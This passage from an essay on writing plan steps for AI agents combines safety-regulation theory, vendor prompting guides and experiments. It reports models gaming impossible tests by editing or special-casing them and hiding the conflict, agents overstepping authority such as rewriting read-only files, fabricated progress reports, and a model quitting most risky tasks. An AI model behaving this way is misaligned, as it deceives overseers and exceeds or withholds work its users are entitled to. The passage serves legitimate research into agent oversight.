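- A risk-management process rule specifies how to arrive at the right behavior. One example is a duty to assess the risks of every new task and control them before starting.
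- An action or state rule specifies the behavior itself, such as wearing approved hard hats on a construction site, or the state to achieve, such as scaffolding with toe-boards of a minimum height.

Goals resemble result verbs and action rules resemble manner verbs, but the match is loose. The toe-board rule, for example, describes a finished state and leaves the method to the builder, so it names a result. That result is narrow and serves a broader one, as "delete the old logs" serves "free up disk space". Safety rules are therefore better evidence about how broad an instruction should be than about which class of verb it should use.

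No type of verb corresponds to a process rule, but a plan can include such rules. For the full disk, one might be "before deleting a directory, find out whether another copy exists, and ask if there is none". This rule leaves the executor to decide which directories to delete and how, and it would have protected the backup even if the writer had forgotten that the backup was there.

Even the hard-hat rule needs some interpretation. Hale and colleagues ask who approves the hats, whether "personnel" includes visitors, and whether the site includes the office. These questions are about the equipment, people and places the rule covers, not the meaning of "wear". Similarly, vague targets led agents in the experiments to make mistakes more often than vague actions did.

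According to Hale and colleagues, someone must eventually decide on a specific action, and the level of the rule determines who. If a regulator sets only a goal, companies must turn it into actions, which takes time, motivation, competence and authority. If the goal is vague rather than measurable, they must also work out what it means. Similarly, "free up some space" leaves the executor to decide how much to free as well as how, whereas "free 20 GB" specifies the amount.

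Action rules spare workers from interpreting a goal, and inspectors can check compliance before an accident, for example by seeing that a machine guard is in place. Action rules suit emergencies, which allow little time to decide, and activities in which people must predict each other, such as driving on one side of the road. But covering the same work takes many more action rules than goals, and each rule has more exceptions. Following one may be dangerous in some circumstances. After an accident that no rule covered, regulators tend to add another.

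The right level also depends on who has to follow the rule. Large firms with complex technology generally prefer goals and can work out the details. Small businesses usually ask for clear, simple rules, and they often ignore process rules or apply only the parts that seem like common sense. Hale and colleagues suggest that a measurable outcome, where one exists, may suit both kinds of firm.

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace rules and contrasts two views of them. On one view, rules are fixed limits that managers impose on workers, and a violation is bad behavior to suppress. On the other, rules are local and changeable, and the workers who construct them are experts. The first view is useful for novices. According to *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, they have no action rules of their own yet and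 may be unable to derive them, so they need rules from experts, at least for a while.

These conclusions come mostly from literature reviews, and few studies compare one style of rule with another. One study of electric utilities found that flexible, outcome-based environmental regulations helped productivity and that inflexible, action-based ones hurt it, but a firm can become more productive without becoming safer. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University commissioned the work behind *Safety regulation* as a discussion of the regulatory burden, which may explain why it covers the costs of detailed rules more than their benefits.

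In a 2018 report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a committee of the US National Academies found the usual labels for regulations, "prescriptive" and "performance-based", too crude. It instead sorted regulations by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one particular risk or the safety of the whole operation. The committee concluded that the best type depends on the hazard, the firms and what the regulator can check. Requiring an end is especially hard when the aim is to prevent a rare disaster, because an unsafe firm can go years without an accident.

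### Verbs that permit a change

Procedure writers also try to standardize what verbs mean. The US Department of Energy's writer's guide for technical procedures includes a list of action verbs with definitions, so that each verb means the same thing in every step. Aircraft manufacturers use a controlled language, Simplified Technical English, whose dictionary gives most approved words a single meaning. For example, "follow" means "come after", not "obey".

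The most useful of these distinctions for AI plans is between "ensure" and "verify" or "check". Under a common convention in plant procedures, a worker who reads "verify that the valve is closed" may look at the valve and report, but may not turn it. "Ensure that the valve is closed" also permits the worker to close it. Not all organizations define the words this way. Some emergency procedures for nuclear plants use "verify" and list in a second column the action to take if the condition doesn't hold. A writer who wants "verify" to forbid changes therefore needs to define it that way.

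"Ensure" may be the broadest result verb a planner can choose. It names a state, leaves the method open, and requires no action if the state already holds. A coding agent told to "ensure the tests pass" could fix the program, but it could also edit the tests. The instruction "check whether the tests pass" doesn't authorize either change.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* offers developers a policy that divides verbs in much the same way. If the request is to answer, explain, review, diagnose or plan, the model should inspect the material and report without changing anything. If the request is to change, build or fix, the model may make local changes within scope and run non-destructive checks. It needs confirmation before taking destructive actions, making purchases, writing to outside systems or significantly expanding the scope.

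The words around the verb matter too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if the user wanted edits, and recommends "change this function" instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes optional text that tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work. The same sentence in a plan could therefore permit more in one system than in another.

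Workers learn a list of defined verbs in training, but a model needs the definitions in its instructions. Without them, it will default to ordinary usage, in which people often use "make sure" and "check" interchangeably. None of the companies has published a test of how reliably its models follow such a list.

### The case for stating the outcome

OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, advises developers to describe the expected outcome, the success criteria and the allowed side effects, and to avoid step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

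OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* contrasts two prompts. The discouraged one tells the model to inspect one thing, then another, compare every field, think through all the exceptions, choose a tool, call it, and explain the whole process. The recommended one begins "Resolve the customer's issue end to end" and then defines success. The model must decide from the available policy and account data whether the customer is eligible, complete any allowed action before it replies, and report what it did and anything blocking the rest. If evidence is missing, it should ask for the smallest missing piece.

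One argument for this style is that the writer of a list of steps must guess what each step will turn up. In the customer's case, the first record may settle the matter or reveal a problem the list doesn't cover. OpenAI also argues that older prompts are too prescriptive because earlier models needed help to stay on track. It says the extra detail can now add noise, narrow the model's search and produce mechanical answers.

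There is also a safety argument for OpenAI's approach, because it doesn't rely on a result verb alone. Its suggested template for complex prompts has separate headings for the goal, success criteria, constraints (including limits on side effects) and stop rules. A stop rule tells the executor when to halt and report instead of trying something else, though OpenAI also uses the term for rules about retrying and asking. In the full-disk example, the constraint "without deleting the backup or the uploads" ruled out all the harmful choices and none of the harmless ones. A stop rule such as "report back if you can't" would also give the executor something acceptable to do when the harmless options run out.

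The phrase "allowed side effects" is also useful because a list of allowed effects, like a list of permitted targets, protects even things the writer forgot to mention. But a writer who follows the template can still fill in the constraints badly, which leaves the executor wide latitude within them.

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives similar advice for writing tasks that test agents. It draws on Terminal Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Contributors to Terminal Bench spent thousands of hours writing and reviewing hundreds of tasks. Bercovich finds that task writers too often tell the agent how to solve the problem instead of describing the end state. For example, a task shouldn't require the text editor Emacs, because an agent that uses Vim has done the job equally well. An instruction should be as broad as possible and as specific as necessary.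 As a rough test, two experts who read it separately should write checking programs that accept the same solutions.

Bercovich accepts a constraint on method only as a measure against cheating. This exception applies in many cases, because agents often find ways to pass a check without doing the work. Bercovich and colleagues have published a dataset of 3,632 such exploits in 331 test environments. The same problem occurs outside benchmarks when an agent edits tests to make them pass. If an executor can reach the stated result in a way nobody would accept, the writer has to restrict the method or specify what must not change. Anthropic suggests telling the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, and why.

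Benchmark tasks also run in controlled environments that the tester can reset. If an agent reaches the end state by wrecking something the checking program doesn't examine, the tester loses a data point. On a company's live server, the same actions could destroy customer records.

### Exact steps for fragile work

Anthropic's current guide, which covers its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, recommends numbered steps "when the order or completeness of steps matters". This differs from OpenAI's advice mostly in emphasis. OpenAI makes an exception for cases where the path matters, and the Anthropic guide also prefers general instructions to prescriptive steps when the aim is good reasoning.

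Anthropic develops the idea further in its advice on skills, which are files of instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends matching the amount of detail to how fragile and how variable the task is:

| Freedom | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Several approaches work, and the choice depends on context | General instructions for reviewing code |
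| Medium | One pattern is preferable, but some variation is fine | A report template that the model can adapt |
| Low | Mistakes are easy, or the sequence must be exact | One command for moving a database to a new format, with no changes allowed |

Anthropic describes three levels of freedom that instructions can leave to an AI model. It compares the highest to an open field, where many routes are safe, and the lowest to a narrow bridge with cliffs on both sides. Google's *Agent Skill best practices* describes the same three levels in nearly the same words.

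The database command in Anthropic's example includes options named "verify" and "backup". An executor told to "migrate the database" might skip the backup, but one that runs the exact command can't. A strict method can therefore build in a precaution if the writer thought of it, just as "by deleting only" can rule one out if the writer didn't.

Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* describes a type of skill for routine maintenance that may destroy things, such as removing storage that no program seems to use. The agent finds the candidates, posts them in the team's chat, waits for a period and then needs the user's confirmation before deleting them. The order matters because colleagues can object only if the wait comes before the deletion. In Hale and Swuste's terms, this is a process rule more than an action rule, because it mainly prescribes how to decide what to delete.

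Newer guides prescribe less method but still make exceptions for dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* adds that the model can run very long tasks with little guidance on method when the goal is clear. Its sample text limits the scope to the user's request or approved plan and still requires the user's consent for destructive steps. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends specifying the outcome and which decisions need the user's input, and its sample text has the model stop to ask before irreversible or destructive actions.

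For payments, Anthropic goes further and restricts the action whatever the goal. Its recommended text tells Claude never to send a payment, even after a person says they have approved it, and instead to prepare a request for someone else to release. Anthropic notes that this text guides the model but does not enforce the rule. If an agent must never pay, the developer should give it a tool that queues payments and no tool that can move money. The wording of the plan then matters much less, because the agent cannot send a payment.

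### What the companies measured

The guides include a few results from the companies' own tests. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports one about the system prompt, the standing instructions that a program gives a model before any request.

| Source | Change to the instructions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Leaner system prompts for coding agents | Scores up roughly 10–15%, tokens down 41–66% |
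| Anthropic, Claude Code | Removed over 80% of the system prompt | No measurable loss on coding evaluations |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Told the model to leave out fixes and extensions nobody requested | Unrequested additions down substantially, no measurable change in task success |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Told the model to check each progress claim against a tool result | Fabricated status reports nearly eliminated |

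The first two results support shorter prompts, but they are weak evidence that prompts should specify outcomes rather than steps. OpenAI mainly advises removing repeated instructions, unneeded examples and wordy tool descriptions, and calls its figures directional. Anthropic also removed examples and repetition. The one rule it quotes in full was about comments and extra documents. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, and the new one tells it to match the surrounding code.

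Both companies also measured success at coding, not damage. Anthropic says it gave strong early guidance partly to prevent worst cases, such as Claude deleting files, and that newer models have better judgment. That may well be true, but an ordinary coding evaluation is unlikely to detect the difference. If a rule prevents one bad deletion in 10,000 runs, an evaluation of 1,000 runs without the rule would have about a 90% chance of recording none.

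The other two results are more relevant to the question, because in each case Anthropic added a limit or a check and left the method open. The Fable 5.1 result is the best evidence in these guides that a writer can narrow a task's scope without making the agent less successful, though it concerns unrequested code, which is usually only a nuisance. The Fable 5 result is relevant to the second mistake that seemed likely in plans, reporting that a method worked without checking. None of the four tests replaced a manner verb with a result verb, or the reverse.

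### Why safety rules and prompts lean different ways

Both traditions reserve exact steps for work in which mistakes have serious consequences and the right sequence is known. Their defaults differ. A plant usually gives its workers a written procedure, while a developer following the newest prompting guides starts with a goal and adds steps only where necessary.

How much detail instructions need depends partly on the executor's skill. AI companies have found that each generation of models needs less help, so they advise customers to delete old instructions. But instructions that suit the powerful Opus may have too little detail for the cheaper Haiku, so Anthropic recommends testing a skill on every model that will use it. Similarly, when an expensive model writes a plan for a cheaper one to carry out, it may leave too much to the executor if it includes only the detail it would need itself.

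An agent can be skilled at a task and still know little about the place where it is working. Anthropic tells developers to think of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who doesn't know their norms. An agent may know several ways to free disk space but have no idea that a directory called "old" holds the only copy of the accounts. It needs little instruction in how to delete files but a lot of information about which ones matter.

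The consequences of an error also differ. A coding agent usually works on files under version control, so a developer can discard a bad attempt. The guides make an exception for irreversible actions, but it depends on the agent recognizing them. Deleting a database is obviously irreversible, but an agent may not realize that restarting a server can destroy unsaved work held in memory. In the experiments on agents, mentioning a shared or production system made almost no difference, which is a reason to name the dangerous actions in advance rather than trust the agent to spot them.

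Instructions also differ in how well the writer can foresee the situation. The writer of a database migration can test the command beforehand, but nobody can write down the steps for fixing a bug whose cause is unknown. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) uses the word "unknowns" for the gap between a user's instructions and the real conditions of the work, and notes that Claude fills such gaps with its best guess of what the user wants. The less the writer foresees, the worse a fixed method will fit and the more guesses a bare goal will require. Some of Anthropic's sample text for Fable models addresses this with another process rule, which tells the model to check, before a restart, deletion or change of settings, that the evidence supports that specific action, because a familiar symptom may have a different cause.

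Hale and colleagues also describe operators and supervisors who together bend rules they consider impracticable. This is a problem for safety managers, but it can keep a bad procedure from doing damage. A model may follow such a procedure more closely. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts literally and thoroughly, and warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in skill files. It recommends auditing those files, since unclear or conflicting guidance may make the model pause and stop work early. An agent could also carry out an outdated step that workers have skipped for years.

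Finally, the two groups want different things. A developer who follows a prompting guide wants the task done, and many of the companies' suggested additions are meant to stop models from giving up or asking too often. Safety rules are meant to prevent events, even if that sometimes leaves work undone. The sample text for GPT-6.2 includes instructions to persist until the result fully satisfies the user's goal and to stop before destructive or irreversible actions. These instructions conflict in the full-disk example, once the agent has deleted the cache and the temporary files and found the logs locked. The agent should ask before touching the backup, and it probably will if it recognizes the directory as a backup. If the directory has a name like "db_old_2", the agent may follow the instruction to persist instead.

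## Plan steps that name both a result and a permitted method

A plan writer can specify in the step itself which method an agent may use and whether it should persist or stop. By definition, a paired step needs only a result and a permitted method. In the full-disk example, such a step never allowed more harmful executions than either part alone, but it sometimes allowed no executions. A usable version therefore also needs an exact target, a frame condition and a stop rule. All five parts fit into about three sentences: "Bring about this result in this target by this method only. Keep these things unchanged. Stop and report if this happens."

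### Three steps rewritten

The step "Clean up the workspace" could be rewritten as "Empty the folder shop/build by running the project's cleanup script, and use no other method. Change nothing outside that folder. If the script fails or files remain, stop and list them."

| Part | Wording | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Empty the folder | Sorting files into subfolders, or running a script that does nothing and calling the work done |
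| Target | shop/build | Deleting this morning's draft, which is somewhere else |
| Manner | Only by running the cleanup script | "git clean", or a deletion command the agent writes itself |
| Frame condition | Change nothing outside that folder | Running the script if it also clears a cache that other projects use |
| Stop rule | Stop and list what remains | A second attempt by another route |

The permitted method and the frame condition both limit side effects, so each can make up for some mistakes in the other. If the writer forgot that the script also clears a shared cache, running it would violate the frame condition. The agent then can't complete the step as written, so the stop rule applies, but the agent will know this only if it reads the script first. If the writer forgot to protect something in the frame condition, the script may not change it.

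The step "Fix the failing test" names the test as the thing to fix, but the writer usually wants a change to the program. An agent could stop the test from failing by repairing the program, editing the test, skipping it, or special-casing its input, which means adding code that recognizes that input and returns the expected answer.

A better version is: "Make the refund test pass by correcting the code in the billing folder. Leave all test files unchanged, and don't write code that treats the test's inputs differently from others. If the test contradicts the specification, stop and explain how." The manner, correcting the billing code, requires the executor to fix the program, not just get the test to pass. The frame condition, which keeps the test files unchanged, doesn't rule out special-casing the test's inputs, so the step has to forbid that separately. The stop rule is needed because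 the test may be wrong, and correct code can't pass a wrong test.

"Remove the contractor's access" leaves open whether to disable the account or erase it. Both end the access, but erasing the account may also destroy the contractor's files and activity log. Disabling it is easy to undo. The step could become: "End the contractor's access to company systems by disabling the account j.ortiz and revoking its keys. Keep the account, its files and its activity log. If you find another working login, finish disabling this one, then report the other."

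Disabling a contractor's account may not end their access, because they may also know a shared password. A step that names both the result and the method exposes that gap, whereas "disable the account" alone would let the executor report success. The stop rule also requires the executor to disable the account before stopping, because an agent that halts as soon as it finds a second login would leave both logins working.

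### Tests that cannot honestly be passed

None of the available experiments compares a step that names both a result and a permitted method with the same step naming only one of them. The closest ones assign agents a result that they can reach only by a method the user doesn't want, then vary the instructions.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two collections of programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification, so any solution that passes has cheated. In one version, two tests require different outputs for the same input. To pass both, a program must do something like count how often it has run and change its answer the second time.

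The researchers tried four prompts on 103 short programming problems of this kind. All four forbade the model to modify the tests. The loosest also required it to pass all of them, and the next dropped that requirement. The strictest also told the model to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if any contradicted the function's described behavior, and not to tailor its code to pass them. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time under each of the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 33 percent. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems.

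The strictest prompt adds a stop rule, another forbidden method and a hint that the tests may be wrong, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a ban on editing tests does little on its own. The models in this setup had no tools for editing files, and they cheated through the code they submitted.

Stricter wording helped less on 349 real software bugs, where agents could edit files and run commands. On the tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 66 percent of the time under a looser prompt and 54 percent under a strict one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 55 percent of the time under the looser prompt and 50 percent under the strict one.

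All of these models are from 2025. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 20 small Python tasks that each had four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs, and the models from Alibaba and DeepSeek in 69 and 65 percent. Those three models recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 95 percent of cases, but clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent.

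Ozer and Nti then added one sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs, which covered these five models and two others that had cheated in 69 and 100 percent of their earlier runs. A note that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect.

This is good evidence for ranking the requirements when a step has more than one. The original instructions named two results that no honest program could achieve together, and many models chose the one that counted as acceptance. The added sentence settled which result to give up, without prescribing a method or telling the agent to stop. However, the tasks were tiny, and the added sentence described exactly the conflict the agents were about to meet, which a plan writer will seldom know so precisely.

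### Permission to stop

A stop rule may need to give the agent a way to stop. In the experiment with real bugs, the strict prompt included an instruction to stop, but the agents worked for a fixed number of turns and received feedback after each failed submission, so an agent that gave an honest answer was pushed to continue. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

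*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) measured how permission to stop affects AI agents outside programming. It tested 12 models in 144 scenarios with simulated tools for banking, door locks, medical records and similar systems. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

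Each model worked under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second permitted it, and the third listed when the agent must quit. For example, the agent had to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. The third prompt also told agents not to quit if they could do something clearly safe or safely find out more. Another language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3.

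Bare permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the list of conditions for quitting raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.007 and 0.03, respectively. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with bare permission noticed that there were two addresses and sent the money to the first one anyway, while the agent with the list stopped and asked. With the list, Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72 percent of the tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 1.78 to 2.11, and it quit 12 percent. The list barely changed the three Llama models, the smallest of which never quit.

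A plan should name the conditions for stopping, since "stop if necessary" leaves the agent to decide when stopping is necessary. The small loss of helpfulness that Bonagiri and colleagues measured may not hold for ordinary tasks, which they didn't test. Every scenario in their tests contained a hidden risk, so stopping was often the right choice. A model that quits 72 percent of risky tasks may also quit many safe ones.

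### Whether agents keep to a procedure

Naming a permitted method in a plan step offers no protection if the executor ignores it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expressed procedures as formal rules about an agent's tool calls, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation", and used a program to check the record of each run against the rules. The study tested seven open-weight models on 12 kinds of workflow, with 360 runs per model. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so the models couldn't answer from general knowledge.

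The models usually chose the right tools but often used them in the wrong order. They passed 65 to 100 percent of the checks on which branch of the procedure to follow, but only 11 to 69 percent of the checks on the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 percent of its runs but passed only 15 percent of the sequence checks. One cause was that models ran steps in parallel when they should have run them in sequence.

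The order of steps hardly matters in arithmetic if the answer is right, but an agent told to "back up the folder, then delete it" can end up with an empty folder and half a backup if it issues both commands at once. Checking only the result can miss this, because the folder is empty either way. The findings suggest that a permitted method is safer written as a single command or script than as a sequence in prose. When the order matters, the plan should make each step wait for evidence that the previous one succeeded, such as a count of the files in the backup.

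### Objections to naming the method

The method may be outdated. A cleanup script that no longer exists does little harm, because it fails and the stop rule applies. A script that still runs but does something different is more dangerous, and the frame condition protects against it only if the agent looks at what the script will do. Outdated methods are less of a problem in plans that an agent writes minutes before acting than in plans a team stores and reuses. Elkoussy and Perez also point out that procedures may need to change partway through, for example when a search returns nothing and the next step becomes pointless. A writer can allow for this by letting the executor skip a step and report why, without letting it substitute another.

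*No permitted method may work.* The agent then stops, and somebody has to return to a task they thought they had delegated. That is a real drawback, though often a smaller one than the damage from an improvised method. More seriously, stopping can itself do harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that halting partway through a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. An agent that has taken a website offline to update it, for example, shouldn't stop while the site is down. Where a half-finished step is dangerous, the stop rule has to specify a safe state to return to, as the contractor example does.

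The writer may choose a worse method than the executor would. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. It examines 21,120 runs in which agents fixed real software bugs under eight versions of a plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan. But a plan that left out one stage, such as the final check, could be worse than no plan. Adding a stage that programmers consider good practice, running the existing tests at the start, made DeepSeek-V3 less successful.

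The agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. In these cases, the standard plan required a test that reproduced the bug, but the agent wrote a faulty test and kept changing its patch to pass it. After repeated runs to rule out chance, there were 4 to 16 such bugs per model, out of 497. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the solutions in training.

A sensible method helps on average, a poor one hurts, and even a good one sometimes misleads an agent. The study measured whether agents succeeded, not what damage they did, and it used older or smaller models, which probably gain more from guidance than current ones do. It supports naming a method the writer has tested and leaving out one that only seems plausible. The writer can also let the agent propose a better method and wait for approval, which uses the agent's knowledge without giving it the final choice.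 In many systems, an AI model writes the plan after looking through the files, so the writer may know as much as the executor.

Agents don't always adopt a worse method when told to. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan so that the test reproducing the bug came after the patch, Devstral-small often still wrote the test first. This may help fix bugs, but a person who approved the plan would have approved a procedure the agent didn't follow.

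Longer steps burden reviewers. "Clean up the workspace" is four words, and its replacement is more than thirty. A reviewer facing forty such steps may skim them all, in which case the added detail does not help. The short version is quicker to read, but only because it leaves the reviewer to imagine what the agent might do. A practical compromise is to state frame conditions that apply throughout, such as "never change test files", once at the top of the plan, and to name both the result and the permitted method only for steps that could do serious damage, so that those steps stand out.

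Conditions stated at the top of a plan may have less effect as the agent's record of its own work grows. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five actions improved success for all four models. The software that runs the agent can repeat the plan without giving the reviewer more to read.

### Other ways to limit the method

A writer can name several methods in order of preference: "Empty the folder by running the cleanup script. If it reports an error, delete the files on the attached list. Otherwise stop." The executor then makes fewer needless stops but still can't invent a method. Each method needs its own failure condition, or the executor may move to the second because the first is slow. The trouble Elkoussy and Perez found with sequences is also a reason to keep the list short.

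Forbidding specific methods leaves all others open, which is useful when most methods are safe and the writer knows the dangerous ones. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how well this works. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent's attempt to edit a file failed because the file was read-only. Some agents changed the file's permissions or found another way to write to it. When the project's standing instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes still did it.

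The other weakness of prohibitions is that the writer has to think of every bad method. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CheatBench* that nobody lists all the dishonest ways to complete a task. They gave nine agents assignments with an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the answers. General reminders like "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them with its next command. Naming the permitted method avoids the need for a complete list, but an agent that ignores a prohibition may also ignore an instruction to use only that method.

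A frame condition alone suits work whose method the writer can't foresee, which is also where the AI companies recommend describing outcomes. On the disk with a second drive, it left the executor all 93 harmless choices, while the pair left two. Qu and colleagues found some evidence that such statements affect agents. They wrote 76 scenarios, each with and without a passage stating what the user had authorized. Three models in Claude Code exceeded their authority in 0 to 4 percent of runs with the passage and 16 to 21 percent without it. In a broader set of scenarios that also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the request, the effect shrank from 17 percentage points to 2.6 for the one model they checked.

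The last alternative is to enforce the method through the agent's tool permissions instead of the text. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two programs. The model overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and in 27.7 percent in Claude Code with its permission checks off. Across the models tested in both programs, agents in OpenHands completed slightly more tasks, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

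Permissions block only the methods that someone thought to block. ImpossibleBench reports that making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Opus 4.1 because it usually cheated that way. Agents could still special-case the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents then did worse on the original tasks.

Blocking a forbidden action also doesn't teach an agent a permitted one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that blocking unsafe actions left few tasks completed both safely and correctly. This is the study behind the finding that Dantas and colleagues cite. How the software responds to a violation matters too. When Elkoussy and Perez had it block a call that broke the procedure and warn the agent, but allowed the agent to repeat the call, five of the seven models followed the procedure better.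 When it ended the run after three violations of the same rule, three models scored lower than with no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

Enforcement also takes work to set up. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's actions against formal rules. Converting the written policy of each of three benchmarks into these rules took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated rules. A few hours is reasonable for a policy that governs thousands of refunds, but far too long for a single cleanup. For a one-off task, a simple permission setting, such as making the tests read-only, may be enough.

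### When a pair is worth writing

A simple comparison of costs shows when to name a method. Let p be the chance that the executor does harm if the step names only the result, and p′ the chance if the step is a full pair. Let L be the cost of that harm, c the cost of writing and reviewing the extra words, s the chance that the permitted method fails and the agent stops, and d the cost of the delay. The pair is worth writing when

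(p − p′) × L > c + s × d.

Suppose the extra words take two minutes, the permitted method fails one time in five, and each stop takes up 15 minutes of somebody's time. The right-hand side is then 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5 minutes. If the agent works on a copy of a project and a mistake takes ten minutes to undo, the pair has to lower the chance of harm by more than 50 percentage points. If a mistake would take 1,000 minutes to undo, or about two working days, half a percentage point is enough. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones the answer depends mostly on the size of L.

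L depends mostly on how reversible a mistake is. If undoing it is quick and complete, L is just the time the undoing takes, so a plan for work under version control can often name only the result. A backup that nobody has tried to restore isn't a good reason to treat a deletion as reversible.

Shared systems raise L because a mistake reaches people who had no part in the plan. They can also make the mistake harder to undo. An administrator can restore a deleted price list, but not recall the orders that customers placed while it was missing. The writer shouldn't count on the agent to be more careful on such systems, since mentioning them made almost no difference in UnderspecBench.

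The writer's knowledge affects p′ and s. A writer who has run the cleanup script on this machine can name it with confidence, but one who has only seen its name may choose a script that fails, which raises s, or one that deletes the wrong things, which raises p′. If p′ is greater than p, the left-hand side is negative and the pair is never worth writing. A larger L then makes naming the method worse, so high stakes alone don't justify it.

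The hardest case is an irreversible action on a system the writer doesn't know well. Naming only the result is unsafe, and so is guessing at a method, but the writer can split the step in two. The first step only gathers information: "Inspect shop/build and report what each file is, who last changed it, and whether another copy exists. Change nothing." The writer, or the planning model, then uses the report to write a second step that names both the files to delete and the permitted method. This adds a round of approval, but whoever chooses the method then knows what is in the folder.
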